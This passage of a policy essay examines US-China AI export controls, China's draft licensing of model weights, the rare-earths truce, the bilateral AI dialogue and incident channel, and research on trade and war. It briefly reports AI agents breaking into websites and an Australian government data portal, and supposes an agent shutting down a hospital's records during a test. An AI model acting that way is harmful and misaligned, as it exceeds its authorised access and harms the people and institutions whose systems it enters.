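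The third test is much vaguer. The draft names no ranking body, and a model could qualify on overall performance, safety, training efficiency or how often people use it. Rankings of AI models often differ, so officials would have wide discretion over which models the rule covers.

### Several ways to sell one model abroad

Whether a developer needs a licence would also depend on how the model reaches its foreign users.

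| How foreign users get a model that meets one of the tests | What the draft would require |
|---|---|
| Through an app, a website or a programming interface | No licence |
| By downloading weights that are already public | No licence |
| From a copy on the developer's own servers abroad | A licence, which may be automatic |
| By running an unpublished copy on their own servers | A licence |

Publishing a new model's weights would also qualify for an automatic licence. The commerce ministry says such exports could go ahead almost as soon as the company reports them. If officials apply the rule as the ministry describes, China would keep a record of open releases without stopping them. These releases matter commercially because free weights have helped Chinese developers win users abroad.

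The ministry also promised easier exports between members of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) when those exports involve sharing technology, training or joint rule-making. WAICO requires very little of its members, but this would give them a benefit for joining. The promise resembles, on a smaller scale, Altman's offer of American models to countries that follow American-led standards, and it suggests a move towards separate blocs.

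One part of the announcement, a registration requirement, took effect at once. Since 16 October, companies have had to register before they sell a listed technology to a foreign owner, license it for use abroad or come under foreign control. The requirement also covers exports that were already under way on that date. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue that imposed registration while the list was still a draft, and thinks officials want better data before they decide what to license.

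In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese developer of AI agents that had moved to Singapore, but a Chinese security review later led to the deal's reversal. Under the proposed clause on foreign control, a similar sale would need an export licence even if the company had moved its head office out of China.

Registration does not seem to have held up the leading developers. DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open releases and overseas licensing by 22 October, according to a state broadcaster's account quoted in IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. This is limited evidence, though, because it covers only two successes, which state media chose to publicise.

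Comments on the draft closed on 15 November, and the ministries had apparently not issued a final version by early December, so the bans and licence requirements are not yet law. Yulchon's *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026), published on 1 December, describes the final scope as undecided, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still called it a proposal two days later.

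### The same number for different purposes

China's commerce ministry says it consulted international practice in drafting the rules. The figure of 10²⁶ operations probably came from American practice. ChinaTalk traces it to a 2023 Biden executive order, and American rules have used it since.

| Subject | China's draft | American controls |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model weights | Licence if the model meets any of the three tests | No general control since November 2026; the earlier one started above 10²⁶ operations |
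| Foreign use of models online | Allowed without a licence | Usually allowed, but Commerce cut off two Anthropic models in June 2026 |
| Data centres abroad | Easier licences for those that Chinese companies build and run | Licence if they give Chinese companies more than 12 million TPP |
| AI chips | Licence for some design technology, but not for finished chips | Licence for many finished chips as well as the technology behind them |
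| Reach beyond the border | Foreign takeovers of companies that own the technology | Some foreign goods made with American technology |
| Easier treatment | WAICO members | Mostly allies and American companies |

The United States and China never had working controls on model weights at the same time. The United States never enforced the control in its Diffusion Rule. According to Morrison Foerster, the Commerce Department formally removed that control in November 2026, a month after China proposed its own. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the department also dropped the related foreign direct product rule. If China adopts its draft unchanged, it will be the only one of the two countries with a standing control on weights.

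The United States and China treat remote access differently, each in a way that suits its position. Chinese developers want foreign customers for their models, so Beijing would not restrict online use. The United States has most of the world's computing power and wants to limit how much of it China uses, so it restricts what Chinese companies can rent.

Each country's controls are partly about the other. The American rules name China as a destination. The Chinese ministry says its draft is not aimed at any country, but the catalogue has been useful against Washington before. According to The Straits Times, Beijing added algorithms to the catalogue in 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its owner sold the app's American business. ChinaTalk describes the catalogue as a list of technologies on which other countries depend.

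Similar rules don't amount to a shared regime. Suppose a company that secretly works for a criminal group asks a Chinese developer for an AI tool that finds software flaws. Beijing becomes suspicious and refuses the licence, so the group tries an American developer. Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement would tell each other about such a refusal. China and the United States have no similar agreement for AI, so the American developer might never learn of it, even if both countries had identical rules.

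The two governments do have a common interest in that example. The Chinese ministry cites attacks by non-state actors as a reason for the draft, and American officials worry about the same thing. A short joint list of tools that neither country would sell to non-state actors, with a promise to tell each other about refused sales, would be a common rule, and neither government would have to give up its controls on the other.

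A shared threshold would also help less in negotiating limits on training than it seems. A joint limit of 10²⁶ operations would not affect any Chinese model released by October 2026, so China could accept it while giving up almost nothing immediately. A limit of 2 trillion parameters would affect some of China's best models. The negotiators would have to renegotiate the thresholds, because a threshold that is convenient for licensing exports need not be fair as a limit on training.

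### Rare earths and a temporary truce

China can also put pressure on the United States through its supply of rare earths and gallium. Rare earths are 17 metals, some of which go into the strong magnets in electric cars, wind turbines and missiles. China mines most of the world's supply and refines more than 90% of it, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). Chipmakers use gallium, and China produces 99% of the world's primary gallium, according to US government estimates in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026).

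In an embargo, these materials are more like oil than chips, because a magnet factory uses them up and has to keep buying more. China can therefore do damage quickly by withholding them.

| Introduced | Chinese control | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Ban on dual-use exports to American military users | In force |
| December 2024 | Ban on sending gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
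| April 2025 | Licences for seven rare earths | In force |
| October 2025 | Licences for five more rare earths, and for some foreign goods made with Chinese rare earths | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

Beijing imposed the December 2024 bans after the Biden administration tightened its chip controls. The October 2025 measures went further by claiming authority over products made outside China, much as the United States does with its foreign direct product rule. In this case the two governments' methods converged, which worsened their trade dispute.

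Trump and Xi agreed to a truce in South Korea at the end of October 2025. China suspended the October measures and the ban on minerals for a year. *The spokesperson of the Ministry of Commerce answers questions from reporters* (2025) records that the United States suspended a rule extending its restrictions on blacklisted companies to their affiliates. *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that the two governments formalised an extension of the truce on 9 November 2026.

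The truce soon came under strain. When the Commerce Department issued its rule on remote access to chips, the Chinese ministry threatened countermeasures and said the rule broke understandings between the two leaders. But on 24 November the ministry extended the suspension of the minerals ban. The next day Washington announced plans for a 20% tariff on Chinese goods, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

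Keohane's theory helps explain why the truce has lasted, since each government knows that the other can quickly bring back its restrictions. Short extensions keep that threat immediate, but they also make it hard for manufacturers to plan, since they cannot build a new supply chain in two months.

This kind of bargain could support rules on AI, but so far it has not. Under the truce, the two governments trade concessions on minerals, tariffs and export restrictions, and neither has to develop AI more safely to keep it going. Chinese pressure is more likely to win looser chip controls than an agreement on testing AI.

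The leverage both countries get from export controls may also weaken. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules* (2026) argues that Beijing is looking for more products to restrict, such as tunnel-boring machines, because other countries are trying to escape their dependence on Chinese rare earths. The United States faces the same problem with chips.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The two governments first agreed to hold official talks on AI when Biden and Xi met near San Francisco in November 2023. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024. In Lima that November, the two presidents affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the new dialogue began, calls this the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. It covers only that decision, and neither side can inspect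 the other's launch procedures to check that a human makes it.

The Geneva channel ended with the change of American administration. Trump and Xi agreed to restart talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). At the leaders' meeting in Washington that September, the two governments committed in writing to hold a dialogue to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, and to set up a channel to communicate about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' versions of these commitments.

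The White House and Chinese texts are nearly the same. The main difference is that the White House text calls the technology "super intelligence", which is Trump's term, and the Chinese text calls it AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House nevertheless said both sides had agreed to use Trump's term.

Before the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. What came out of the meeting was less definite, and most of it comes from one side or the other:

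- The Chinese account included a pledge of greater cooperation on AI. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* noted that Washington had not yet published its own.
- China's state news agency reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should prevent security risks and keep AI under human control.
- Trump told NBC that both leaders favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what that meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).
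- Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that it should not act autonomously in major military actions.

Bessent's version would be the most important if both governments confirmed it, because it goes well beyond nuclear weapons. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* did not find it in any written statement from the talks. Xi's reported words are compatible with it but don't mention weapons. If China later deployed drones that chose their own targets, it could say it had never promised otherwise. The two sides could also disagree about which military actions were "major".

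### What the incident channel lacks

Neither government's September text defines an incident. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether the term covers a stolen model, a cyberattack that uses AI or a market crash. He also asks who will answer on each side. Berkowitz adds that it is unclear what notice each side would owe the other.

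Suppose an American company's AI agent breaks into a Chinese hospital's network during a test and shuts down its records. For the channel to work, several things have to happen quickly:

1. The company notices and tells the US government. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need domestic systems that require major developers to report serious incidents. The United States has no general federal law of that kind.
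2. American officials decide whether the case is serious enough to pass on. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks the channel will probably deal with serious physical or economic harm, which would include this attack. An agent that entered the network and left without doing damage might not count.
3. They reach someone in Beijing who understands the technology and has the authority to act. Triolo expects that this would take dedicated technical staff. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, thinks an incident that affects nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly.
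4. The Chinese officials believe them. The United States would have to show that the attack was an accident, perhaps by sharing the agent's logs, without revealing how to repeat it.

The last step is the hardest because the logs that would reassure Beijing might also contain details of an unreleased model or of other weaknesses in Chinese networks. Triolo thinks the channel's survival depends on how well it protects sensitive information. Without some agreement on what evidence to share, a government could use the channel to deny a deliberate attack, and its rival would have little reason to believe an honest warning.

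### First step or upper limit

People who see the talks as a first step expect little from them yet. Sisson expected no breakthrough in November but said that even a modest agreement could become a foundation for later ones. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thinks the realistic aim for now is to discuss how each country sees the risks and what it can do at home to reduce them. Such discussions could make national safety rules more alike without a treaty. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 already lists loss of control among its risks, so the two sides have some shared concerns to discuss.

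Others think there may be little room for further agreement. Chris McGuire, a former official on the US National Security Council, suggested that the September results could already be close to the most the two countries can agree on. In his view, China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes any cooperation harder. Chan thinks an AI arms control treaty is very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Trump said at the Shenzhen summit that the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI.

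Chan adds that Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to talk. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese commentators instead see his interest in talks as a sign that Washington fears losing that lead. If each government thinks the other is negotiating out of weakness, each has a reason to wait for better terms.

The pessimists have the better case on binding limits on training or military AI. Neither government has offered to accept such limits, and both are still adding export controls. Exchanging incident warnings is more promising because it would give neither country much of an advantage over the other. By Grieco's reasoning about relative gains, even a very suspicious government could therefore accept the exchange. Advice on testing is harder to share because it might help the country that is behind more than the one ahead.

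The Cold War hotline, which many people compare to the new channel, gives some support to both views. Washington and Moscow agreed to set it up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, but it did not require either of them to report anything. They did not agree to notify each other of accidents that might set off a nuclear weapon until 1971. At the same pace, the United States and China would agree to a similar duty for AI in 2034. Their channel would first have to survive the next change of American administration, and the Geneva talks did not survive the last one.

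## What research on trade and war has found

The truce between the United States and China has held partly because each can quickly cut off something the other needs. Political scientists have long debated whether this kind of dependence also makes war less likely. The two traditional answers contradict each other, and neither takes much account of how governments bargain.

### Lost trade and vulnerability

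Liberal theorists of international relations think trade promotes peace because war interrupts it. If two countries each gain $50 billion a year from trading with each other, each would lose that sum in a war, along with lives and cities. Montesquieu made an early version of this argument in 1748. It also motivated France's proposal after the Second World War to put the French and German coal and steel industries under a common authority, which eventually grew into the European Union.

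Realists answer that dependence is a weakness. A country that imports its oil has to worry that the seller will stop selling, and it may seize an oilfield while it still has the fuel to do so. *Trade Expectations and Great Power Conflict* (Snyder 2015) finds considerable evidence for both views.

### Why a costlier war may not bring peace

The liberal argument has a gap, because if trade makes state B more reluctant to fight, state A can see that and demand more from B. *Investing in the Peace* (Gartzke, Li and Boehmer, 2001) illustrates this with two states in dispute over $100.

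A and B each have an even chance of winning a war over the $100. War would cost A $20, so A can expect $30 from fighting. A knows only that war would cost B between $0 and $40, and B has an incentive to say the cost is low. If A offers B $30, B will fight when its war costs are below $20, so the chance of war is one half.

Now suppose that each state would also gain $10 from trade if they stayed at peace. A knows this and takes B's gain for itself by cutting its offer to $20. B still gets $30 in total, so it fights in the same cases as before, and the chance of war is still one half.

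This example assumes that A aims its offer at the average B. If A chose whichever offer paid best on average, the result would be different:

| | A's offer | Chance of war | A's average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trade | $30 | 50% | $50 |
| No trade | $40 | 25% | $52.50 |
| Trade worth $10 to each | $20 | 50% | $60 |
| Trade worth $10 to each | $40 | 0% | $70 |

A's best offer is $40 with or without trade. With trade, that offer eliminates the risk of war, partly because A doesn't want to risk its own $10. So higher costs can fail to bring peace, but Gartzke and colleagues go too far if they mean this usually happens.

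Morrow (1999), in *How Could Trade Affect Conflict?*, concludes more cautiously that trade has two opposing effects. It makes a potential aggressor less willing to fight and so less likely to start a dispute, but it also makes the target more willing to give way, which makes starting one more attractive. Without more information, nobody can say which effect is larger.

An exception is a war so damaging that B would rather concede everything. In the example, B could not expect to gain anything by fighting if war cost it at least $50. Nuclear war is damaging enough to make a country concede everything, but losing a trading partner seldom is, unless the dispute is over something minor.

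### Showing resolve without fighting

Gartzke and colleagues still think that economic ties promote peace, but for a different reason. They argue that wars often start because neither side can tell whether the other is bluffing. A government can't prove it is ready to fight just by saying so, since a weak government would say the same, but its rival has reason to believe it if it gives up something valuable. States with close economic ties can do this by damaging those ties, while states without them have fewer ways to show they are serious without using force.

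The signal works well only if the government can interrupt the exchange and the interruption also hurts the other side. A government that hurts only itself shows great determination but weakens its bargaining position.

The first example is the Agadir crisis of 1911, in which France and Germany quarrelled over Morocco. Talks broke down in July and war seemed close. France and Britain began to withdraw money from German banks, which led to a financial crisis in September that threatened Germany's currency. In November Germany accepted a French protectorate over Morocco.

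Their second example is from 1956, when Britain and France attacked Egypt after it nationalised the Suez Canal. The United States started selling British pounds and threatened to block Britain's access to the International Monetary Fund. Britain ordered a ceasefire the day after the selling began.

Both cases show that financial pressure can settle a crisis, but they are weaker evidence that it replaced a war. Gartzke and colleagues concede that the United States might not have used force over Suez anyway. The three countries in the Agadir crisis were at war three years later, so a successful signal may only postpone a conflict.

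### What a state expects from future trade

Dale Copeland, a political scientist at the University of Virginia, tried to reconcile the liberal and realist arguments in his book *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015). Copeland thinks a dependent state cares less about how much it trades today than about whether the trade will continue. A simple version of this trade expectations theory is

**V = pB − (1 − p)C**

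where V is the value of staying at peace, p is the chance that trade continues, B is its benefit and C is the cost of a cut-off. C can be larger than B because a country that trades reorganises its economy around the trade, and is worse off after a cut-off than if it had never traded at all.

With a benefit of 10 and a cost of 20, the formula becomes 30p − 20:

| Chance that trade continues | Value of peace |
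|---|---|
| 90% | +7 |
| 80% | +4 |
| 67% (two-thirds) | 0 |
| 50% | −5 |
| 20% | −14 |

If the chance of continued trade is below two-thirds, the state expects to lose from its dependence. It may still prefer peace, because war could be worse. If it values war at −10, for example, it will prefer peace until that chance falls below one-third. The volume of trade is the same in every row of the table, so a study that measured only current trade would miss the change.

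In a debate with three reviewers, Copeland explains his measure of dependence with an example (*Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11*; McAllister, Fordham and colleagues, 2016). A country with an output of 100 might produce 110 if it trades but only 85 if that trade is later cut off. Copeland puts its dependence at 25, the difference between the two, whereas liberals count only the gain of 10 and realists only the loss of 15. In this example, the value of peace is negative if the chance that trade will continue is below 60%.

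### Japan before 1941

Copeland's main case is Japan, whose leaders had since about 1890 seen Manchuria, in north-eastern China, as the key to their country's growth. World trade recovered through most of the 1920s, so they had some reason to expect that they could buy what they needed. But the United States raised its tariffs in 1930, world trade collapsed, and in 1941 the United States cut off oil exports to Japan.

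In Copeland's reading of the archives, Japanese leaders thought their economy might eventually recover from losing American oil. But the United States and the Soviet Union had plenty of oil and would keep growing in the meantime, so Japan would fall behind them militarily. Tokyo tried three rounds of diplomacy to get the embargo lifted. It moved decisively towards war only in late November, when it was clear that President Roosevelt would not relent.

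Copeland also has a controversial explanation for Roosevelt's refusal. He argues that Japan would have used restored oil supplies to attack the Soviet Union, which was then struggling to hold off Germany, and that Roosevelt kept the embargo in place knowing it would turn Japan against the United States instead.

The reviewers accept much of the evidence but doubt that it supports the theory so neatly. Patrick Shea points out that Japan attacked after trade had already collapsed, when it had little trade left to form expectations about. He adds that, on Copeland's account, Japan would have gone to war with some country whether or not it got the oil. Copeland replies that he set out to explain why Japan fought the United States in particular.

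Benjamin Fordham thinks Copeland gives too little weight to Japanese politics. Political assassinations helped determine who was making decisions in Tokyo by 1941, and many of those men were willing to start a war they expected to lose. Different leaders might have accepted American terms under the same embargo.

### What forty crises can prove

Copeland looked at 40 periods of crisis and war among great powers between 1790 and 1991. He concludes that his theory helps explain 65% of them, a realist theory 28%, and the liberal theory 7%.

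The last figure is almost worthless as a test, because a theory about why wars don't happen will do badly in a sample made up mostly of wars and crises. Suppose 100 quarrels would have led to crises if the countries had not traded, and trade prevented 90 of those crises. A researcher who studied only the ten that still happened would find that trade had failed every time. Fordham gives the example of the United States and Britain, which the sample leaves out after their 1895–96 dispute over Venezuela's border because they stayed at peace. Morelli and Sonno (2017) make the same objection in *On Economic Interdependence and War*. A later book by Copeland, reviewed by Air University Press, covers 250 years of American foreign policy and also tries to explain why great powers avoid conflict.

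A harder problem is knowing what leaders expected. Snyder thinks Copeland's book leaves open important questions about how to develop and test the theory. Monteiro and Debs (2018) cite Snyder in *An Economic Theory of War* when they object that Copeland doesn't trace expectations back to objective features of the international system. If researchers can learn that a government was pessimistic only by reading its papers after it has gone to war, the theory is not much use for prediction.

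Gartzke (2017), in *Theoretical and Methodological Reflections on Economic Interdependence and War*, adds that optimism about trade doesn't remove the problem of relative gains, since both governments may foresee that one will gain more. Copeland answers this kind of objection by arguing that the state that gains less also gets leverage, because its partner has more to lose if trade is cut off. Richard Maass, the third reviewer, doubts that this is a good bargain, since the partner will be stronger by the time the state tries to use that leverage.

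### What the statistics show

Most statistical studies compare dyad-years, meaning one pair of countries in one year, to test whether pairs that trade more have fewer militarised disputes. These are incidents in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another, and few become wars.

Barbieri (1996), in *Economic Interdependence*, studied 14,341 dyad-years (one pair of countries in one year) from 1870 to 1938, which included 270 disputes and 14 wars. She controlled for whether the two countries were neighbours, allies, democracies or unequal in power. Low and moderate dependence reduced the likelihood of a dispute, but extensive dependence increased it. Trade had no influence on whether wars occurred.

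*Assessing the Liberal Peace with Alternative Specifications* (Russett and Oneal, 1999) replied with data from 1950 to 1992 and found that trade reduced disputes. The different period probably does not explain the whole disagreement, because *The Kantian Peace* (Oneal and Russett, 1999) extended the data back to 1885, covering most of Barbieri's period, and found that the benefits were not limited to the Cold War.

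Gartzke and colleagues thought investors react more nervously than traders to the risk of war, so researchers had concentrated too much on trade. They studied pairs of countries that were neighbours or included a major power from 1951 to 1985, and measured foreign investment and financial openness, meaning how few restrictions governments placed on moving money. For a typical pair of neighbours, the estimated chance of a new dispute in a given year was 1.05%. It fell to 0.28% if both investment and financial openness were one standard deviation higher.

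That is a large effect, but it comes from only 2,133 dyad-years, because investment figures were missing for most of the others. A fixed exchange rate is also a financial tie, but countries that fixed their currency to a major power's had more disputes with that power, perhaps because many were former colonies with older grievances.

*Trade and War, Revisited* (Ito, 2025) compares each pair of countries with itself over time, from 1976 to 2014. About 44 in every 10,000 observations in the data had a dispute. For two democracies, doubling their trade is associated with about 3 fewer disputes per 10,000 observations. The estimated effect is about a quarter as large for a democracy and an authoritarian state, such as the United States and China, and Ito finds no clear effect for two authoritarian states.

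Ito also measured how much each country's exports depend on parts and materials from the other. As with ordinary trade, these supply chain links were associated with fewer disputes between democracies, but with little or no reduction between authoritarian states. For mixed pairs, the estimated effect was about three-fifths as large as for democracies, so supply chain links may matter more to these pairs than ordinary trade does. The data end before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

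### Why the studies disagree

Much of the dispute between Barbieri and her critics comes from how they measure dependence. Oneal and Russett divide the trade between two countries by the size of each economy and use the lower result. Barbieri divides it by each country's total trade. Morelli and Sonno give her formulas:

- **Salience = √(share A × share B)**, where each share is the part of a country's total trade that it does with the other
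- **Symmetry = 1 − the difference between the two shares**
- **Interdependence = salience × symmetry**

The choice can reverse the ranking of two pairs. In this invented example, all four countries have an economy of 100:

| | Total trade of each country | Trade with each other | Oneal and Russett's measure | Barbieri's measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two closed economies | 5 | 4 | 4% | 0.8 |
| Two open economies | 80 | 16 | 16% | 0.2 |

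By Barbieri's measure, the closed economies are four times as interdependent as the open ones, although they would lose much less if trade stopped. Oneal and Russett's measure is therefore closer to the economic loss that liberals expect from war. Barbieri's better identifies countries with few other trading partners, which is closer to what realists worry about.

Morelli and Sonno suggest measuring two countries' dependence on each other by dividing their imports from each other by their combined total imports. This takes into account how easily each could turn to other suppliers. On this measure, more dependent pairs have fewer disputes.

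Conflict, or the prospect of it, can also reduce trade. Companies avoid building factories in a country that theirs may soon be fighting, and governments discourage trade with enemies, as the United States did with the Soviet Union. Countries at peace with each other would therefore trade more even if trade did nothing to prevent war. Hegre, Oneal and Russett (2010), in *Trade Does Promote Peace*, estimated both effects at once and found that trade reduces conflict and conflict reduces trade.

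But the problem is hard to remove. Ito tried using the tariff preferences that rich countries give to poor ones, since these should affect trade without directly affecting the risk of war. After he corrected apparent errors in an earlier data set, the method no longer gave usable results. He instead compared disputes with trade in previous years, which helps less when a conflict has built up over a long time.

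Great-power wars are too rare for statistical analysis to be very informative. Suppose trade halved the risk of war, and half of Barbieri's dyad-years had high trade. About 9 of the 14 wars in her data would then be between low-trade pairs and 5 between high-trade pairs. If trade made no difference, chance would still put 5 or fewer wars among the high-trade pairs about one time in five. Her finding that trade has no influence on wars is therefore compatible with a large effect.

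*Globalization and Peace* (Schneider and Barbieri, 1999) reviewed the field and found that then-recent mathematical models predicted trade would have little effect on conflict, or in one case increase it, while much of the statistical work found a direct link between the two.

### A few states and a few goods

None of these studies directly tests what happens when a few powerful states depend on each other for a few goods that are hard to replace. They average over many pairs of countries and mostly measure trade by value. Ito's results hardly changed when he left out oil and natural gas, so trade in other goods evidently goes with peace too, but this doesn't show what dependence on oil does by itself.

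Morelli and Sonno measured how much each country relies on foreign inputs to make its exports. When two countries relied on them to a similar degree, trade between them was associated with fewer disputes. When one relied on them much more than the other, this association was no longer clear, and disputes were more likely if only one of the two had oil and that oil was near the border. Morelli and Sonno call these results preliminary.

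Gartzke also doubts that trade is often large enough to matter once a serious war is possible. He estimates that under 4% of pairs of countries since the Second World War have traded enough that losing all of it would fundamentally change the cost of fighting. But a critical good could matter far more than its price suggests, as oil did for Japan.

Broad trade between two states probably makes minor disputes a little less likely, though the effect is smaller when one of them is authoritarian. There is no good statistical evidence that dependence on a few critical goods prevents a major war. The Japanese case suggests that such dependence can help cause such a war if the dependent state expects to be cut off permanently. Cutting off advanced chips would take effect more slowly than the oil embargo did.

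Gartzke and Copeland also give conflicting advice about when to use such dependence. Cutting off a critical good is a convincing way to show resolve, but it also makes the buyer doubt that future supplies are safe. In the earlier example, a threat that lowered the chance of continued trade from 80% to 60% would lower the value of peace from +4 to −2. The American oil embargo seems to have had both effects. Copeland writes that Tokyo understood the warning not to attack the Soviet Union, and within months Japan attacked the United States. A restriction with clear and achievable conditions for lifting it would carry less of this risk, because the buyer could still expect trade to resume.

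## Whether one regime or several would make conflict more likely

A single AI regime could give buyers that confidence by guaranteeing chips to every state that passed its inspections. It would also give governments new things to disagree about. Compared with two separate blocs, it could make war between the United States and China more or less likely by affecting four possible causes of war. A government may think it has little to lose by fighting, fear that a supplier is about to cut it off, mistake an accident for an attack, or want to strike before its rival pulls too far ahead.

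### The cost of war and the fear of a cut-off

In a merged regime, the United States and China would depend on the same chip suppliers, so a war would do more economic damage to both than if each had its own suppliers. This would probably do least to deter a major war, because a government willing to risk losing its cities to nuclear attack is unlikely to hold back to protect its chip imports. It could do more to deter a small clash at sea, where lost trade would be a larger share of the total losses.

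Fear of a future cut-off is harder to compare across the two outcomes. Two complete blocs would have little left to cut off, while a merged regime would keep China dependent on foreign chips, giving it more to lose if the regime broke down. By Copeland's reasoning about trade expectations, a country is in the worst position when it still needs foreign supplies but expects to lose them. China is roughly in that position now and would stay there for years on the way to self-sufficiency. A merged regime would remove the fear only if China believed that Washington could not cut off the chips unilaterally.

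### When an accident looks like an attack

The Straits Times reports that the OpenAI agents that broke into websites in 2026 also got into an Australian government data portal. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in the article, thinks it is unclear how Washington or Beijing would reassure the other government if agents reached sensitive infrastructure in its country.

A simple denial may not be enough, because a guilty government would issue one too. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives an example from July 1914. Russia sincerely warned Germany that it would not tolerate military action against Serbia, but German leaders dismissed this as bluster because Russia had reason to give that warning whether or not it would fight.

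Fearon, like Gartzke and colleagues, thinks a signal has to involve a sacrifice to be convincing. To show that it hadn't planned an intrusion by an AI agent, Washington might have to share the agent's logs and also make the developer shut the model down. A government that had planned the attack would be reluctant to do either.

Inspectors in a merged regime might already know which models were running and where, which would make an accident easier to prove. Sarah Kreps argues in the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that uncertainty about rivals' abilities and intentions is more dangerous than the abilities themselves. If she is right, much of the benefit of a common regime would come from the information it produced. Separate regimes could exchange some of that information too.

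### The motive to strike before a rival pulls ahead

Fearon describes how two states, A and B, can go to war even if they understand each other's strength and motives perfectly. A is growing stronger. Both would prefer a deal based on the present balance of power to a war, but A can't bind itself to keep that deal once it is strong enough to demand more. Fearon calls this a commitment problem. B may attack now to avoid having to accept a worse deal later, even if it doesn't expect A to attack.

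In Fearon's model, the matters in dispute are worth 1 in each period, and the winner of a war controls them from then on. B attacks if

**δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²**

where p₁ is A's chance of winning a war now, p₂ is its chance from the next period onwards, and c is what a war would cost B. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is how much a state values a gain in the next period compared with the same gain now.

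As an invented example, suppose A is the United States and B is China, which has just lost access to advanced chips. Let δ be 0.8, so permanent control of the disputed matters is worth 5. A war would reduce China's payoff by 1.5. The United States has a 40% chance of winning now and would have a 60% chance in the next period.

- If China fights now, it has a 60% chance of a prize worth 5 and pays 1.5 for the war, so it expects 1.5.
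- If China waits, the most the United States can offer is everything in the present period, worth 1. From the next period the United States will take 90%, the most it can demand without provoking a war. China's remaining 10% is worth 0.4 today, for a total of 1.4.

China therefore attacks. Fairly small changes would keep the peace:

| Situation | American chance now | American chance next period | δp₂ − p₁ | c(1 − δ)² | Result |
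|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden shift | 40% | 60% | 0.08 | 0.06 | China attacks |
| Sudden shift, but war costs China 2.5 | 40% | 60% | 0.08 | 0.10 | Peace |
| Controls have already weakened China | 50% | 60% | −0.02 | 0.06 | Peace |
| Gradual shift of 5 points a period | 40% | 45% | −0.04 | 0.06 | Peace |

In the gradual case, America still ends up with a 60% chance of victory, but no single step is large enough to make China attack.

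Export controls are most likely to lead to war when they threaten the excluded state with a large, rapid loss of power but leave it strong enough to fight. A chip embargo would leave China nearly as strong as before at first, so it could still fight. But its relative position would worsen over years, which gives both governments time to bargain.

A sudden advance in AI could remove that time. *War as a Commitment Problem* finds that preventive wars, first strikes and fights over things that affect future bargaining power all involve large, rapid shifts in power. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly everything) and argues that there is a significant risk of war before one state develops it.

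In past wars, this motive seems usually to have combined with others. German leaders in 1914 feared the growth of Russian power, but Fearon doubts that this fear caused the war by itself. It made them more willing to take risks in a crisis that began over something else. Chip controls could have a similar effect on China in a crisis over Taiwan.

A merged regime could reduce the motive to attack by sharing chips. Fearon notes that a rising state may give away some of its new strength to avoid being attacked. But the other side may use what it gets to demand more. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few small islands partly for that reason, and the two countries went to war. This problem is most serious when even the smallest possible concession changes the balance of power a great deal, so it is probably less serious for chips, which a government can sell a few thousand at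 a time.

### How far AI could shift power between nuclear states

Fearon argues in the 2025 collection that AI is unlikely to shift power between nuclear states enough to justify panic. North Korea has about 2% of China's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. An AI-assisted attack meant to destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons would need thousands of uncertain steps to go right, and nobody could rehearse it realistically. The defender could also add decoys or find other ways to deliver its weapons.

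If this is right, the second row of the table is a better guide to a major war than the first, because nuclear weapons make fighting so destructive. The United States could become much richer through AI and still be unable to impose whatever terms it liked. But Fearon does not rule out war, because nuclear states can still compete over who will accept more risk. The danger grows the more each state cares about what is at stake.

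Karl Mueller, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, adds that a government might still attack if it wrongly believed its rival was about to gain a decisive advantage. Mueller also points out that China may not want to stop American progress, since it could let American companies lead and then copy or steal their results.

### Taiwan's "silicon shield"

*Beyond the Silicon Shield* (2026) notes that many people think Taiwan's dominance in advanced chips protects it from a Chinese invasion. The journalist Craig Addison called this idea the "silicon shield". In one version, China would not destroy factories its own economy needs. In the other, the United States and its partners would defend Taiwan to protect their chip supplies.

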